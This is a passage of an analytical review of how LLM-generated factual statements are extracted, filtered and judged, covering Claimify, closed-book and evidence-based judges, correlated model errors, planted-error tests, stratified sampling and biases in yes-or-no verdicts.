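1. A program splits the answer into sentences and keeps the neighboring sentences as context.
2. In the selection stage, a model decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable. It then keeps the sentence, trims it to the checkable part or drops it.
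3. In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows two readings. If readers would probably agree on the meaning from the context, it makes that meaning explicit. Otherwise it drops the sentence.
4. In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into claims that stand alone.

The second and third stages run three times for each sentence, which moves on if at least two of the runs succeed.

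For the evaluation, three people labeled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers and found a checkable claim in 63% of them. The others included advice, opinions, speculation, broad statements and sentences that only introduced a list. The comparison covered five earlier methods: AFaCTA, Factcheck-GPT, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD.

| Method | Checkable sentences kept | Uncheckable sentences dropped |
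|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% |

SAFE and DnD have no instructions for handling a sentence without a factual claim, and they extracted claims from nearly everything. Evidently the instructions must say explicitly that the model may return nothing. VeriScore's instructions do, but it returns nothing too often and loses almost a third of the good sentences. All of these results come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so current models may well do better.

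Claimify's lead may be somewhat overstated. One of the three annotators was a Claimify author, who also settled disagreements in the main round, so the labels probably lean toward the standard that the method applies. The annotators' agreement in the first practice round was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.72 after two rounds of discussion. The crowdworkers for *GenericsKB*, who also had to judge usefulness, agreed on 70.1% of sentences, or 0.52 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa). No judge can match every annotator when people disagree this much about which sentences are empty.

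A checkable sentence can still be generic. Claimify dropped a sentence about the many archaeological discoveries of the 21st century because it was too broad, but it kept "Islamic calligraphy developed various styles and scripts over time and across regions". That sentence is checkable, but the same could be said of almost any art form that lasted for centuries. A filter for knowledge would also need to test for substance.

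Metropolitansky and Larson also measured missing context, using their own criterion. For each extracted claim, a model wrote a version with as much context as possible, and an automated search looked for evidence for both versions. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 14% of claims from the three other extraction methods, although all four methods try to make claims stand alone. Some changes may be due to the search, since longer, more specific claims are harder to support. Even so, these rates are far above the 1.7% that the judges for *ClaimDB* flagged. The texts differ, but one likely reason is that a judge who reads a claim alone mostly notices phrases like "the question above", while this test also catches missing context that the wording doesn't reveal.

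### Rewriting instead of rejecting

A filter that can only keep or discard statements loses the good parts of the defective ones it discards. Claimify can often save those parts by trimming the sentence. From a sentence about neutron stars spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removed the opinion and kept the number. When Metropolitansky and Larson let the selection stage drop sentences but not trim them, the score for including checkable content and leaving out the rest fell from 83.7% to 74.7%. When they removed the stage, the score fell to 54.4%.

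Adding words is riskier than removing them. Suppose a model writes "It halves the memory needed for the optimizer's state" after a line about gradient checkpointing, which saves a different kind of memory. The statement is false, but a second model that sees only this sentence might make it true by replacing "It" with "Storing the state in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers". The first model would then get credit for a fact it never stated, and the study would be measuring the second model's knowledge.

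Claimify has some protection against this. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reader can see what the rewriter added. It expands an abbreviation only if the question or the surrounding text contains the full form. If the context can't settle an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, even when part of the sentence is clear. It dropped at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason with any of the three models tested. Some of them probably didn't need to be dropped. For example, Claimify dropped a line about "hydrogen and biofuels as alternative fuels for transportation and industry" because hydrogen might be only for transportation and biofuels only for industry, though few people would read it that way.

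A model judged that the original text supported 99.0% of Claimify's claims but only 89.1% of DnD's. The audit by Yang and colleagues rejected 4,986 statements from the Llama models. Rewriting them all to make them usable would add about 50 unsupported claims at Claimify's error rate and more than 500 at DnD's.

Their judge would also need more context, at least the subtopic and the neighboring lines. In a study of what a model knows, it may be better to return the defective line to the model that wrote it and ask for a version that stands alone. The new version could still add content that the original lacked, but that content would come from the model under study. Keeping both versions would let the researchers count repaired statements separately.

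## Judging whether a statement is true

A judge can often spot a heading, an unclear "it" or an empty remark from the sentence alone. Truth is harder to judge because it depends on facts outside the sentence. "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" and "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1935" have the same grammar and level of detail, so a judge has to know the date or look it up to tell which is false.

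In *closed-book judging*, the judge assesses a statement using only what it retained from training. In *evidence-based judging*, it receives passages from documents and assesses whether they support the statement. The audit by Yang and colleagues is closed-book.

### What a closed-book judge gets wrong

A closed-book judge can only compare a statement with what it learned in training. It will probably pass a false statement if it learned the same mistake as the generator, and it may reject a true one if it never learned the fact.

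Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, give an example of a wrong rejection. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists the Concordia Prize among the awards of the Czech president Václav Havel. Llama 3 70B rejected this statement from memory alone but confirmed it when given a web page that listed Havel's awards.

Language models have many gaps in their factual knowledge. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) released *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that models answer from memory. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100. The questions are meant to be difficult, and newer models may well do better. Recognizing a fact is also easier than recalling it, but a judge that can't recall a date has little basis for rejecting a plausible wrong one.

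Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, measured how well language models judge claims without looking anything up. They combined nine collections of claims, which came from people, sentence templates and language models. They gave three small models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters, ten examples and had them reason about each claim and rate how likely it was to be true. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, which is 50% for guessing.

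The small models averaged 72.0% from memory and 77.5% when they also saw five snippets from a web search. GPT-4.1, a larger model, reached 84.0% from memory, but still ranked about one pair in six in the wrong order. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because another model had decided which claims were true in one of the nine collections.

A validity filter requires a yes-or-no verdict, and closed-book judges appear to perform worse when they have to give one. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, tested four open models on facts that people had labeled. The facts came from NELL (here, a collection of sports facts) and DBpedia (a general database drawn from Wikipedia). Each model received six examples and then gave a one-word verdict on every fact.

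| Judge | NELL: true facts accepted | NELL: false facts rejected | DBpedia: true facts accepted | DBpedia: false facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R (32B) | 88% | 57% | 62% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (685B) | 82% | 65% | 52% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 91% | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 72% | 78% | 52% | 72% |

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier version of the model that Yang and colleagues used as their judge, rejected almost half of the true DBpedia facts. Using its pass rate as a measure of the database's accuracy would have given 47%, compared with 85% based on the human labels. A spot check with GPT-4o gave no real improvement on either database.

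A pass rate can also be close to the share of true statements even when many individual judgments are wrong. Llama-3.1 accepted 88% of the NELL facts, and 91% were true. But in 1,000 such facts, it would wrongly reject about 82 true ones and accept about 51 of the 90 false ones, leaving more than half of the original errors in the filtered collection. The pass rate hides this because the two kinds of error partly offset each other.

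DeepSeek approved a much larger share of the statements, 86%, in the audit by Yang and colleagues. This is probably because thousands of documents repeat the basics of deep learning, while many DBpedia facts concern people and places that few documents mention. A closed-book judge is probably least reliable on the more obscure statements from the audit's narrow subtopics.

### Errors that models share

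Using a different model as the judge helps only with errors that the judge and the generator don't share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, they compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random errors would match 33% of the time, because each question had three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

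Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's counted errors because it makes fewer real ones.

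Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions that it had answered incorrectly.

The same effect in a closed-book audit would narrow the gap between weak and strong generators, and could also lower the strongest generators' scores. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, the largest Llama scored slightly below the middle one. The larger model may have made more mistakes, or it may have stated more facts that DeepSeek had never learned. The audit can't show which explanation is correct.

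More recent models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses 400 times. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges each err on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.6% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so each judge would share about three in five of the other's errors.

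Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model. The judges were choosing the better response, which is a different task from checking facts, so the exact figures won't carry over. But they suggest that a strong judge is more independent of a weak generator than of another strong model, so a filter that works well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama may miss more of the errors in a frontier model's statements.

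Shared errors can have causes other than shared knowledge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of judging systems, called decision models, made errors on the same items, and that using each vendor's more capable tier didn't change this. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and conventions that the rubric leaves unstated. A better rubric could state those conventions, but it couldn't correct a false belief that the judges share. People may hold that belief too, so even the human labelers behind the 0% factual error rate that Yang and colleagues report could have missed such errors.

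### When the judge says "false"

Most audits don't examine the discarded statements, but Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined some in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*. Four models wrote short statements of the knowledge needed to answer exam questions, such as the standard temperature used with the ideal gas law. GPT-4o then used web search to judge about 4,000 of these statements True or False, with instructions to answer False if it found any inaccuracy.

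The judge marked 232 statements false, or about 6%. The researchers reviewed a random 100 of them:

| Finding on review | Statements |
|---|---|
| The statement was false | 33 |
| It was imprecise but acceptable in ordinary use | 25 |
| It could be true or false depending on the reading | 23 |
| It was true, but the judge lacked the knowledge | 13 |
| It left something out without being false | 6 |

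Of the 100 rejections reviewed, the judge was clearly right about only a third. If that sample is typical, about 77 of the 232 rejected statements were false, so the error rate among the 4,000 was closer to 2% than 6%, leaving aside any false statements the judge passed. The reviewers were checking their own collection and knew the judge's verdicts, so they may have been generous to the statements. But even a reviewer who counted every ambiguous statement as false would have agreed with only 56 of the 100 rejections.

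Nearly half of the rejections (48) concerned strictness or ambiguity. Better search wouldn't have settled those, because the facts weren't in dispute. One example is the earlier statement about Adam's default settings, which are right for PyTorch but not for Keras. A rubric could include a rule to accept a statement that is correct in ordinary technical use, or to accept an ambiguous one if its most natural reading is true. Yang and colleagues' prompt requires factual correctness but has no such rule, so some of the 4,986 statements their judge rejected were probably true and informative. The share of such statements could be quite different from the one in this review, because their judge also rejected fluff and fragments and had no search tool.

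Hwang and colleagues didn't examine any of the roughly 3,700 statements that the judge marked true, so their review can't show how many of those were false. If 2% were, the judge would have missed 74 errors, about as many as it caught. Estimating the actual number requires checking a sample of the approved statements as well.

### Checking statements against documents

In evidence-based judging, the judge relies on text that anyone can inspect instead of its own memory. Giordano and Razniewski's benchmark of 10,000 names uses a typical procedure. Each statement consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Robbie Ryan, born in, 1970".

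1. For each name, a program collects the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. It splits them into passages of at most 500 characters, on average 464 passages per name.
2. An embedding model finds the ten passages closest in meaning to the statement.
3. A judge, Google's Gemma 4 26B, reads the statement and the ten passages. It then decides whether the passages entail the statement, contradict it or leave its truth undetermined. If they conflict with each other, it must answer "undetermined". It also gives its reasoning.
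4. Only entailed statements count as correct. Their share of all the checked statements is the model's precision.

The judge's label matched a human's on 84% of 100 statements. Another 100 items tested the reverse task, deciding whether a model's list covers a fact from the documents, and the labels matched on 75% of them. Overall agreement was 80%. With samples this small, the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower.

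Giordano and Razniewski also ran a larger control that needed no human labels. They submitted 7,479 facts taken from the Wikipedia articles, and 91.5% passed. About one in twelve failed even in this near-best case, where the source of every fact was among the passages. Of the facts taken from web pages, only 56.2% passed, partly because the search for passages missed the right one and some of the extracted statements were garbled or off topic.

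A statement that fails this check may still be true. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat. The ten passages gave its location only as Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat, so the judge labeled the statement "undetermined". Across the 20 models tested, 24.2% of statements were undetermined and only 11.5% were contradicted. A statement can be undetermined because no collected document contains the fact, because the right passage wasn't among the ten, or because the judge required nearly the same wording. In a test on 100 names, the 20 collected web documents contained only 41% of the information found in 200.

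How researchers count undetermined statements can change a comparison a lot:

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 84.4% | 55.1% | 29 points |
| Undetermined | 8.9% | 30.5% | |
| Contradicted | 6.7% | 14.4% | |
| **Entailed, leaving out undetermined** | 92.6% | 79.3% | 13 points |

If the judge's other verdicts are right, between 55% and 86% of DeepSeek's statements are true. GPT-5.4 scores higher with either way of counting, but more than half of its lead comes from counting unconfirmed statements as wrong. Doing so lowers the score most for a model that states obscure facts, because fewer documents mention such facts.

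Adam and Kliegr used a stricter version of the method. Their judge had to ignore its own knowledge and decide whether the evidence directly proved a statement, gave some indication that it was true, or didn't support it. Only direct proof counted as confirmation. They tested the judge on 1,719 true biomedical statements and as many generated false ones, with research abstracts as evidence. It confirmed only 44% of the true statements, and 88% of the statements it confirmed were true, which means it also confirmed about 6% of the false ones. Such a filter suits a database in which every entry needs a source, but using it to count what a model knows would miss more than half of the true statements.

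Documents also contain mistakes. If the ten passages come from tutorials that repeat the doubtful explanation of batch normalization, a judge that follows its instructions should answer "entailed". Unlike with a closed-book judge, though, a reader can see which passages led to the verdict and look for better ones.

Before using this method, Yang and colleagues would have to build a collection of documents that includes textbooks, papers and software manuals, because no single encyclopedia article settles a general principle of training neural networks. One paper may also support a claim such as "larger batches often generalize worse" while another contradicts it, and the claim would then be undetermined under the rule for conflicting passages.

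### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can plant errors to measure how many false statements a judge passes. As one control, Giordano and Razniewski took 3,065 Wikipedia facts and replaced each object with one from another subject's entry, for example by giving one person another's birthplace. The judge passed only 2.2% of the altered statements.

This shows that the judge rarely invents support, but the test is fairly easy. The passages will seldom support a birthplace taken from a randomly chosen person, and the judge doesn't have to notice that it is wrong, because a statement judged "undetermined" also fails. A judge that always answered "undetermined" would score 0%, so the 2.2% is informative only alongside the 91.5% of genuine facts that passed.

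Errors that models make on their own tend to be closer to the truth. In the same benchmark, one model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 instead of 1970, and another called Marie-Françoise Plissart French instead of Belgian. The judge caught both errors, but a passage about an artist's work in France could easily seem to support the wrong nationality. Errors in technical statements can be even subtler, such as "always" in place of "usually" or a missing condition.

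Closed-book judges also seem to catch planted errors more easily than real ones. Researchers made the false facts in the FactBench collection by altering true ones. Marchesin and colleagues' four models rejected 77% to 94% of these, compared with 43% to 82% of the errors in NELL and DBpedia. The collections differ in other ways, so the planting may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing a judge only on planted errors will probably overestimate how many real errors it catches.

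Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, built a harder test, with small errors inside long answers. They started from 100 questions with correct answers of 250 to 700 characters. For each answer, a model wrote a faithful paraphrase and then four versions with more and more altered facts. In one example about American independence, the first altered version changes only the date, from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by the last version British rule has become Spanish rule.

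A good judge's scores should fall with each step. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means the scores always fall in the right order and 0 means the scores and the order are unrelated.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| One model call scores the whole answer (six models) | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| A model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets its own check (three versions) | 0.94 to 0.96 |

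The single-call judges were given the correct answer, so their lower results must come from overlooking altered details or weighing them inconsistently, rather than from missing knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.86 as a single-call judge scoring whole answers and 0.94 when it only split answers into claims for a smaller model to check. Gharsallah and colleagues also cite FBI, a 2024 benchmark in which judges missed more than half of the planted drops in quality.

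The judges in this test were open models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may miss fewer errors. Some of the planted errors were also easier to spot than intended. In the independence example, the altered text still calls the holiday the Fourth of July, so a careful reader would notice the wrong date without seeing the correct answer.

Splitting a statement into separate facts matters little if it contains only one, but much more for the long textbook statements in *Encyclo-K*. It could also help in the audit by Yang and colleagues, because a judge that gives one verdict on a sentence with five facts may miss the one that is wrong.

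### Using verdicts to choose what people check

Even an unreliable judge can save human labor. Marchesin and colleagues use model verdicts only to decide which facts people should check, and then calculate a database's accuracy from the human labels alone. They use stratified sampling, which divides a collection into groups (strata) and samples from each.

1. Four models give a yes-or-no verdict on every fact, and the average of their verdicts is the fact's score.
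2. A program averages the scores of all the facts about the same subject.
3. It sorts the subjects into at most ten strata with similar scores.
4. People label a sample from each stratum, in proportion to its size.
5. The estimate is the accuracy that people found in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of all facts.
6. The sampling continues until the margin of error is at most five percentage points.

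This saves labels because a group in which nearly everything is true needs only a small sample. Take an invented collection that is 84% true. A simple random sample would need about 207 labels for a five-point margin. Now suppose the models' verdicts separate the collection into a large group (80% of the statements) that is 95% true and a small one that is 40% true. The variance, which determines how many labels are necessary, is then:

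Without groups: 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134

With groups: 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.2 × (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.086

The same margin now takes about 132 labels, or 36% fewer. If the models' verdicts did not help predict accuracy, the groups would all be about equally accurate and the saving would disappear, but the estimate would still be unbiased. A closed-book pass rate can be biased because every error the judge makes directly affects it.

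Marchesin and colleagues simulated the procedure 1,000 times on each collection and compared it with the best existing method, which samples subjects without using strata:

| Collection | Labels without strata | Labels with strata | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 54 | 54% |
| DBpedia | 224 | 195 | 13% |
| FactBench | 252 | 200 | 20% |

The saving was smallest on DBpedia, where the models' scores had little relation to whether the facts were true. Perfect strata would have reduced the number of labels needed there to 46, so better judges could still save much more. The models' verdicts cost at most $7 per collection, while expert labels cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

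Getting four verdicts on every fact in a very large database would be expensive, so for three versions of a database with 20 million facts, the models judged only 50,000 facts per version. Small models trained on those verdicts scored the rest. This saved about 8% to 15% of the human time.

Knowledge statements about deep learning aren't grouped by subject, but researchers could group them by the 25 subtopics or sort them one by one. The audit by Yang and colleagues already provides two strata, 31,495 approved statements and 4,986 rejected ones. A proportional sample of 200 would contain about 173 approved and 27 rejected statements, which should be enough for a fair estimate of how many statements are valid overall. But with only 27 labels, the estimated share of rejected statements that were valid could have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. Measuring how much real knowledge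 the filter discards would therefore require labeling more rejected statements.

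## The yes-or-no verdict: lost information and shifting strictness

A judge that answers only YES or NO gives no reason for a rejection. Suppose the audit prompt of Yang and colleagues receives these four made-up lines:

| Line | Why the judge might answer NO | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Adam's default learning rate in PyTorch is 0.1." | It is false. The default is 0.001. | Nothing. It is a genuine error. |
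| "Neural networks learn from data." | It is generic. | Telling the generator to be more specific |
| "Common causes of vanishing gradients:" | It is a fragment. | Requesting full sentences, or deleting such lines with plain code |
| "PyTorch's GRU layer applies the reset gate after the matrix multiplication." | It is true, but the judge has never come across it. | Giving the judge the documentation |

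A GRU is a network layer for processing sequences, and PyTorch's version differs from the original design in this small way to run faster. A judge model that lacks this fact might answer either way, but NO is a reasonable answer to a claim it can't confirm. The prompt requires every condition to hold, so one failure is enough for a NO, and all four lines can get the same verdict.

Their measured accuracy would then be 0%, although only one of the four is false. Accuracy can also hide differences between models. Suppose models A and B each write 100 statements, of which 80 are valid. A's other 20 are 18 errors and 2 empty remarks, while B's are 2 errors and 18 empty remarks. Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but a database built from A's unfiltered output would contain nine times as many errors as one built from B's.

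The yes-or-no verdicts alone can't show why the code-tuned model scored low in probabilistic methods. If most of the extra rejections were false statements, the model may well have forgotten some statistics, as Yang and colleagues suggest. But the model may know just as much and write in a different style if most of them were headings, or comments separated from the code they describe.

### The hidden cut-off

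A one-word verdict also leaves out how sure the judge was. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a program that stores only the word throws the probability away. Suppose a judge's probabilities of YES for ten statements are 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.10. Real probabilities often aren't well calibrated, but if these are, then three in four statements with a probability of 0.75 are valid, for example. The probabilities add up to 7.18, so about seven of the ten statements should be valid.

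A judge that approves every statement above 0.5 passes eight of the ten, and one that approves only those above 0.8 passes five. The reported accuracy is therefore 80% with the first judge and 50% with the second, even though both have the same information about the statements.

The position of this cut-off is the judge's strictness. A lenient judge has a low cut-off, which gives it high sensitivity and low specificity, and a strict judge has the reverse. Moving the cut-off trades false passes for false rejections but doesn't make the judge better at telling good statements from bad ones. The audit prompt doesn't specify how sure the judge must be, so the judge applies its own, unknown cut-off.

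### Judges that approve too much

In Jain and colleagues' experiment on programming feedback, most judges missed over three quarters of the invalid comments, which shows how lenient a cut-off can be. Six models commented on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and people labelled the resulting 5,973 comments. Only 453 were invalid, of which 362 made an incorrect suggestion and 91 referred to code the student hadn't written.

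The labelling rules probably contributed to the judges' leniency. The human labellers counted redundant comments, such as an explanation of what the code does, as valid. The task therefore had no equivalent of the audit's ban on fluff, and a mistake was the only good reason to reject a comment. To find one, a judge had to work out what the student intended, what the program actually did and whether the proposed fix would work, and if it missed the mistake, it approved the comment.

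Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest of any judge. Applied to 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, the rates work out like this:

| | Judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid comments approved (of 925)** | 888 | 775 |
| **Invalid comments approved (of 75)** | 56 | 35 |
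| **Pass rate** | 94% | 81% |
| **Invalid share of approved comments** | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Gemini removes 21 more bad comments than the lenient judge, but it also removes 113 more good ones, which makes it worse for measuring quality. The true share of valid comments is 92.5%. The lenient judge overstates it by about two points, while Gemini understates it by more than eleven.

The choice of judge could greatly change a model's apparent quality. According to the human labels, 92.8% of the comments by Qwen Coder Plus were valid. The 14 judges' estimates of this share ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

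### How the question affects the answer

People asked whether they agree with a statement tend to say yes, whatever the statement is. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. An either-or question might be "What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the permitted answers. The yes-or-no versions would be "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

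If wording made no difference, each model would reject the claim equally often in all three versions. The shares below come from 3,394 English questions:

| Model | Rejections, either-or | Rejections, yes-or-no | Rejections, "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
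| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

Switching from an either-or question to a yes-or-no question increased rejections by 31% for Llama-3.3-70B and by 203% for Mistral, with the other models in between. Every model made more correct rejections (20% to 181% more) and more wrong ones (12% to 330% more).

Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no" regardless of what it means, but a tendency to reject whatever claim the question puts forward fits the counts better. If the models favored the word itself, they would also say "no" too often when asked whether they disagree. A "no" to that question accepts the claim, so they should have rejected fewer claims than in the either-or version, but all five rejected more. Braun's percentages for the disagree version compare "no" answers with either-or rejections. They should be compared with either-or acceptances, since both accept the claim, and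 by that measure "no" became less common.

For a validity filter, the distinction between a tendency to answer NO and a tendency to reject claims hardly matters. Answering NO to "Is this statement valid?" also rejects the claim, so either tendency would lower the pass rate. But the evidence is narrow, because Braun tried only one wording per version and found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

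There is also evidence of a lean in the other direction, toward "yes". Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, asked nine open models more than 37,000 yes-or-no questions about 594 short texts from law, finance and medicine. Each text came with dozens of questions, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The right answer was "yes" for half of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every question whose right answer was "yes" for 19.2% of the texts, but every question whose right answer was "no" for only 0.3%. Most of the other models had the same imbalance, which a lean toward "yes" would produce.

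Braun tested the same size of Llama 3.1, and both collections take legal tasks from a benchmark called LegalBench. So the same model can lean toward rejection on one set of legal questions and toward "yes" on another. The most likely reason is the phrasing, since many of the questions in *Framing QA* end in "correct?" or "right?", which invites agreement. The models' accuracy on these questions was also close to chance, at 52% to 61%, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little besides the phrasing to base its answer on. The same may be true of a judge assessing an obscure statement from memory.

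An easy test would be to replace "YES or NO" with "VALID or INVALID" in the audit prompt, rerun it, and measure how much the pass rate changes.

### Detailed prompts and extra rejections

Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the YES-or-NO format (their judges answered TRUE or FALSE) and changed the rest of the prompt. Ten recent models judged 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard exam questions. Each model used three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, which gives 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The published error rates translate into these counts:

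| Prompt | Accuracy | False passes | False rejections | False passes as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instruction | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Fuller instruction, four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed principles, steps and 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The three prompts had similar accuracy, but the detailed prompt reduced false passes by a quarter and tripled false rejections. Reasoning effort barely affected accuracy or leniency.

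The detailed prompt is more demanding as well as longer, so its length may not be what makes judges stricter. The judge must reject a response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible, and for any missing part. After comparing the final answer with the correct one, the judge must also check that the reasoning is sound. A long prompt that listed reasons to be forgiving might well have made judges more lenient.

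The count of false rejections may also be too high. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave an answer the same verdict, that verdict became its label. This set 553 of the 600 labels, and a person set the other 47. Two thirds of the votes came from the less demanding prompts. Of the detailed prompt's 226 false rejections, 139 were on answers labelled by vote. Some of those could be correct rejections of a right answer with faulty reasoning, which the other prompts didn't ask judges to look for.

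The average also combines models that behaved very differently. With the brief prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to the audit's judge, made 19 false passes and 4 false rejections. With the detailed one, it made 22 false passes and 54 false rejections, so it became stricter on good answers without catching any more bad ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's verdicts hardly changed between prompts. Over all prompts, 97% of its errors were false passes, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because another Gemini model wrote the answers, but the experiment can't confirm that.

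### Why some judges are lenient and others strict

Most of the results so far concern judges that approve too much, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found judges that approve too little. Models wrote plans for machine learning research, each of which had to satisfy a list of specific requirements. Three experts per plan marked which requirements it met, as did GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 89% to 98% of the time when it marked a requirement as unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it marked one as met.

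These rates are nearly the reverse of those for programming feedback. The experiments differed in the model, the information supplied, the instructions and the human standard, and these differences could explain the conflict.

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a judge in both studies. It was the strictest of the 14 judges of programming feedback, with a sensitivity of 84%. It was the most lenient of the three judges of research plans, yet its sensitivity there was only 45% to 49%. Models differ in strictness under the same prompt, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found, but the same model can also be lenient on one task and severe on another.

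Supplying the correct answer doesn't explain the direction of the errors either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were all given it, which is presumably why they were so accurate, but with the brief prompt four fifths of their remaining errors were still false passes. Lack of knowledge can make a judge reject more often, though, and probably did when DeepSeek-V3 judged obscure DBpedia facts from memory.

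The instructions explain more. Goel and colleagues had each judge check the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, such as sufficient detail, no overlooked flaws, a well-justified rationale and low cost. A requirement counted as met only if the judge found no violation at all. Small errors accumulate quickly under such a rule. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation of each guideline 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a good plan passes all seven checks is:

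0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

A judge that wrongly faults good work 10% of the time on each guideline would therefore reject more than half of it. With a 15% error rate, only 32% of good work would pass. Both error rates are within the range that Goel and colleagues observed. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that finds a plan vague may also find it badly justified, so the judge would reject less good work than these calculations suggest.

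One of their early experiments supports this explanation. Small models that graded the requirements directly were often too lenient. Telling the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude Sonnet 4's.

However, the judge looked strict partly because the experts were lenient. They tended to mark a requirement as met if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. A judge that looked for a fully specified solution was bound to disagree with them, and it isn't obvious that the judge was wrong. Similarly, the judges of programming feedback would have looked stricter if the human labellers had accepted vague or partly wrong suggestions.

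Language models are therefore neither lenient nor strict judges in general. The data are too limited for a firm conclusion, but judges fairly consistently approve too much when rejection requires finding a subtle mistake, and reject too much when the instructions give them many separate grounds for rejection or the facts are unfamiliar.

The audit prompt has features of both situations. Its four conditions and three grounds for NO give the judge many reasons to reject a statement, and some of the statements are obscure. But a subtle error in a fluent technical sentence is hard to find, especially from memory. The judge could therefore be too strict about good statements that look bland and too lenient about precise ones that are wrong, and a single pass rate would combine both kinds of error. If the judge wrongly failed good statements on each of the four conditions only 2% of the time, again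 independently, it would reject about 8% of them, which is as large as the gap in accuracy between the smallest Llama and the middle one.

### Two grades, three grades or a scale

A yes-or-no verdict still has advantages. A filter has to keep or discard each statement, and sensitivity and specificity apply directly to a verdict with two values. Models also follow the format reliably. In Braun's experiments, 99.4% of the answers to yes-or-no questions consisted of the one word requested. Jain and colleagues had their judges return a structured list, and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the comments they were supposed to assess. Newer models follow formats better, but a one-word answer still leaves less room for formatting errors.

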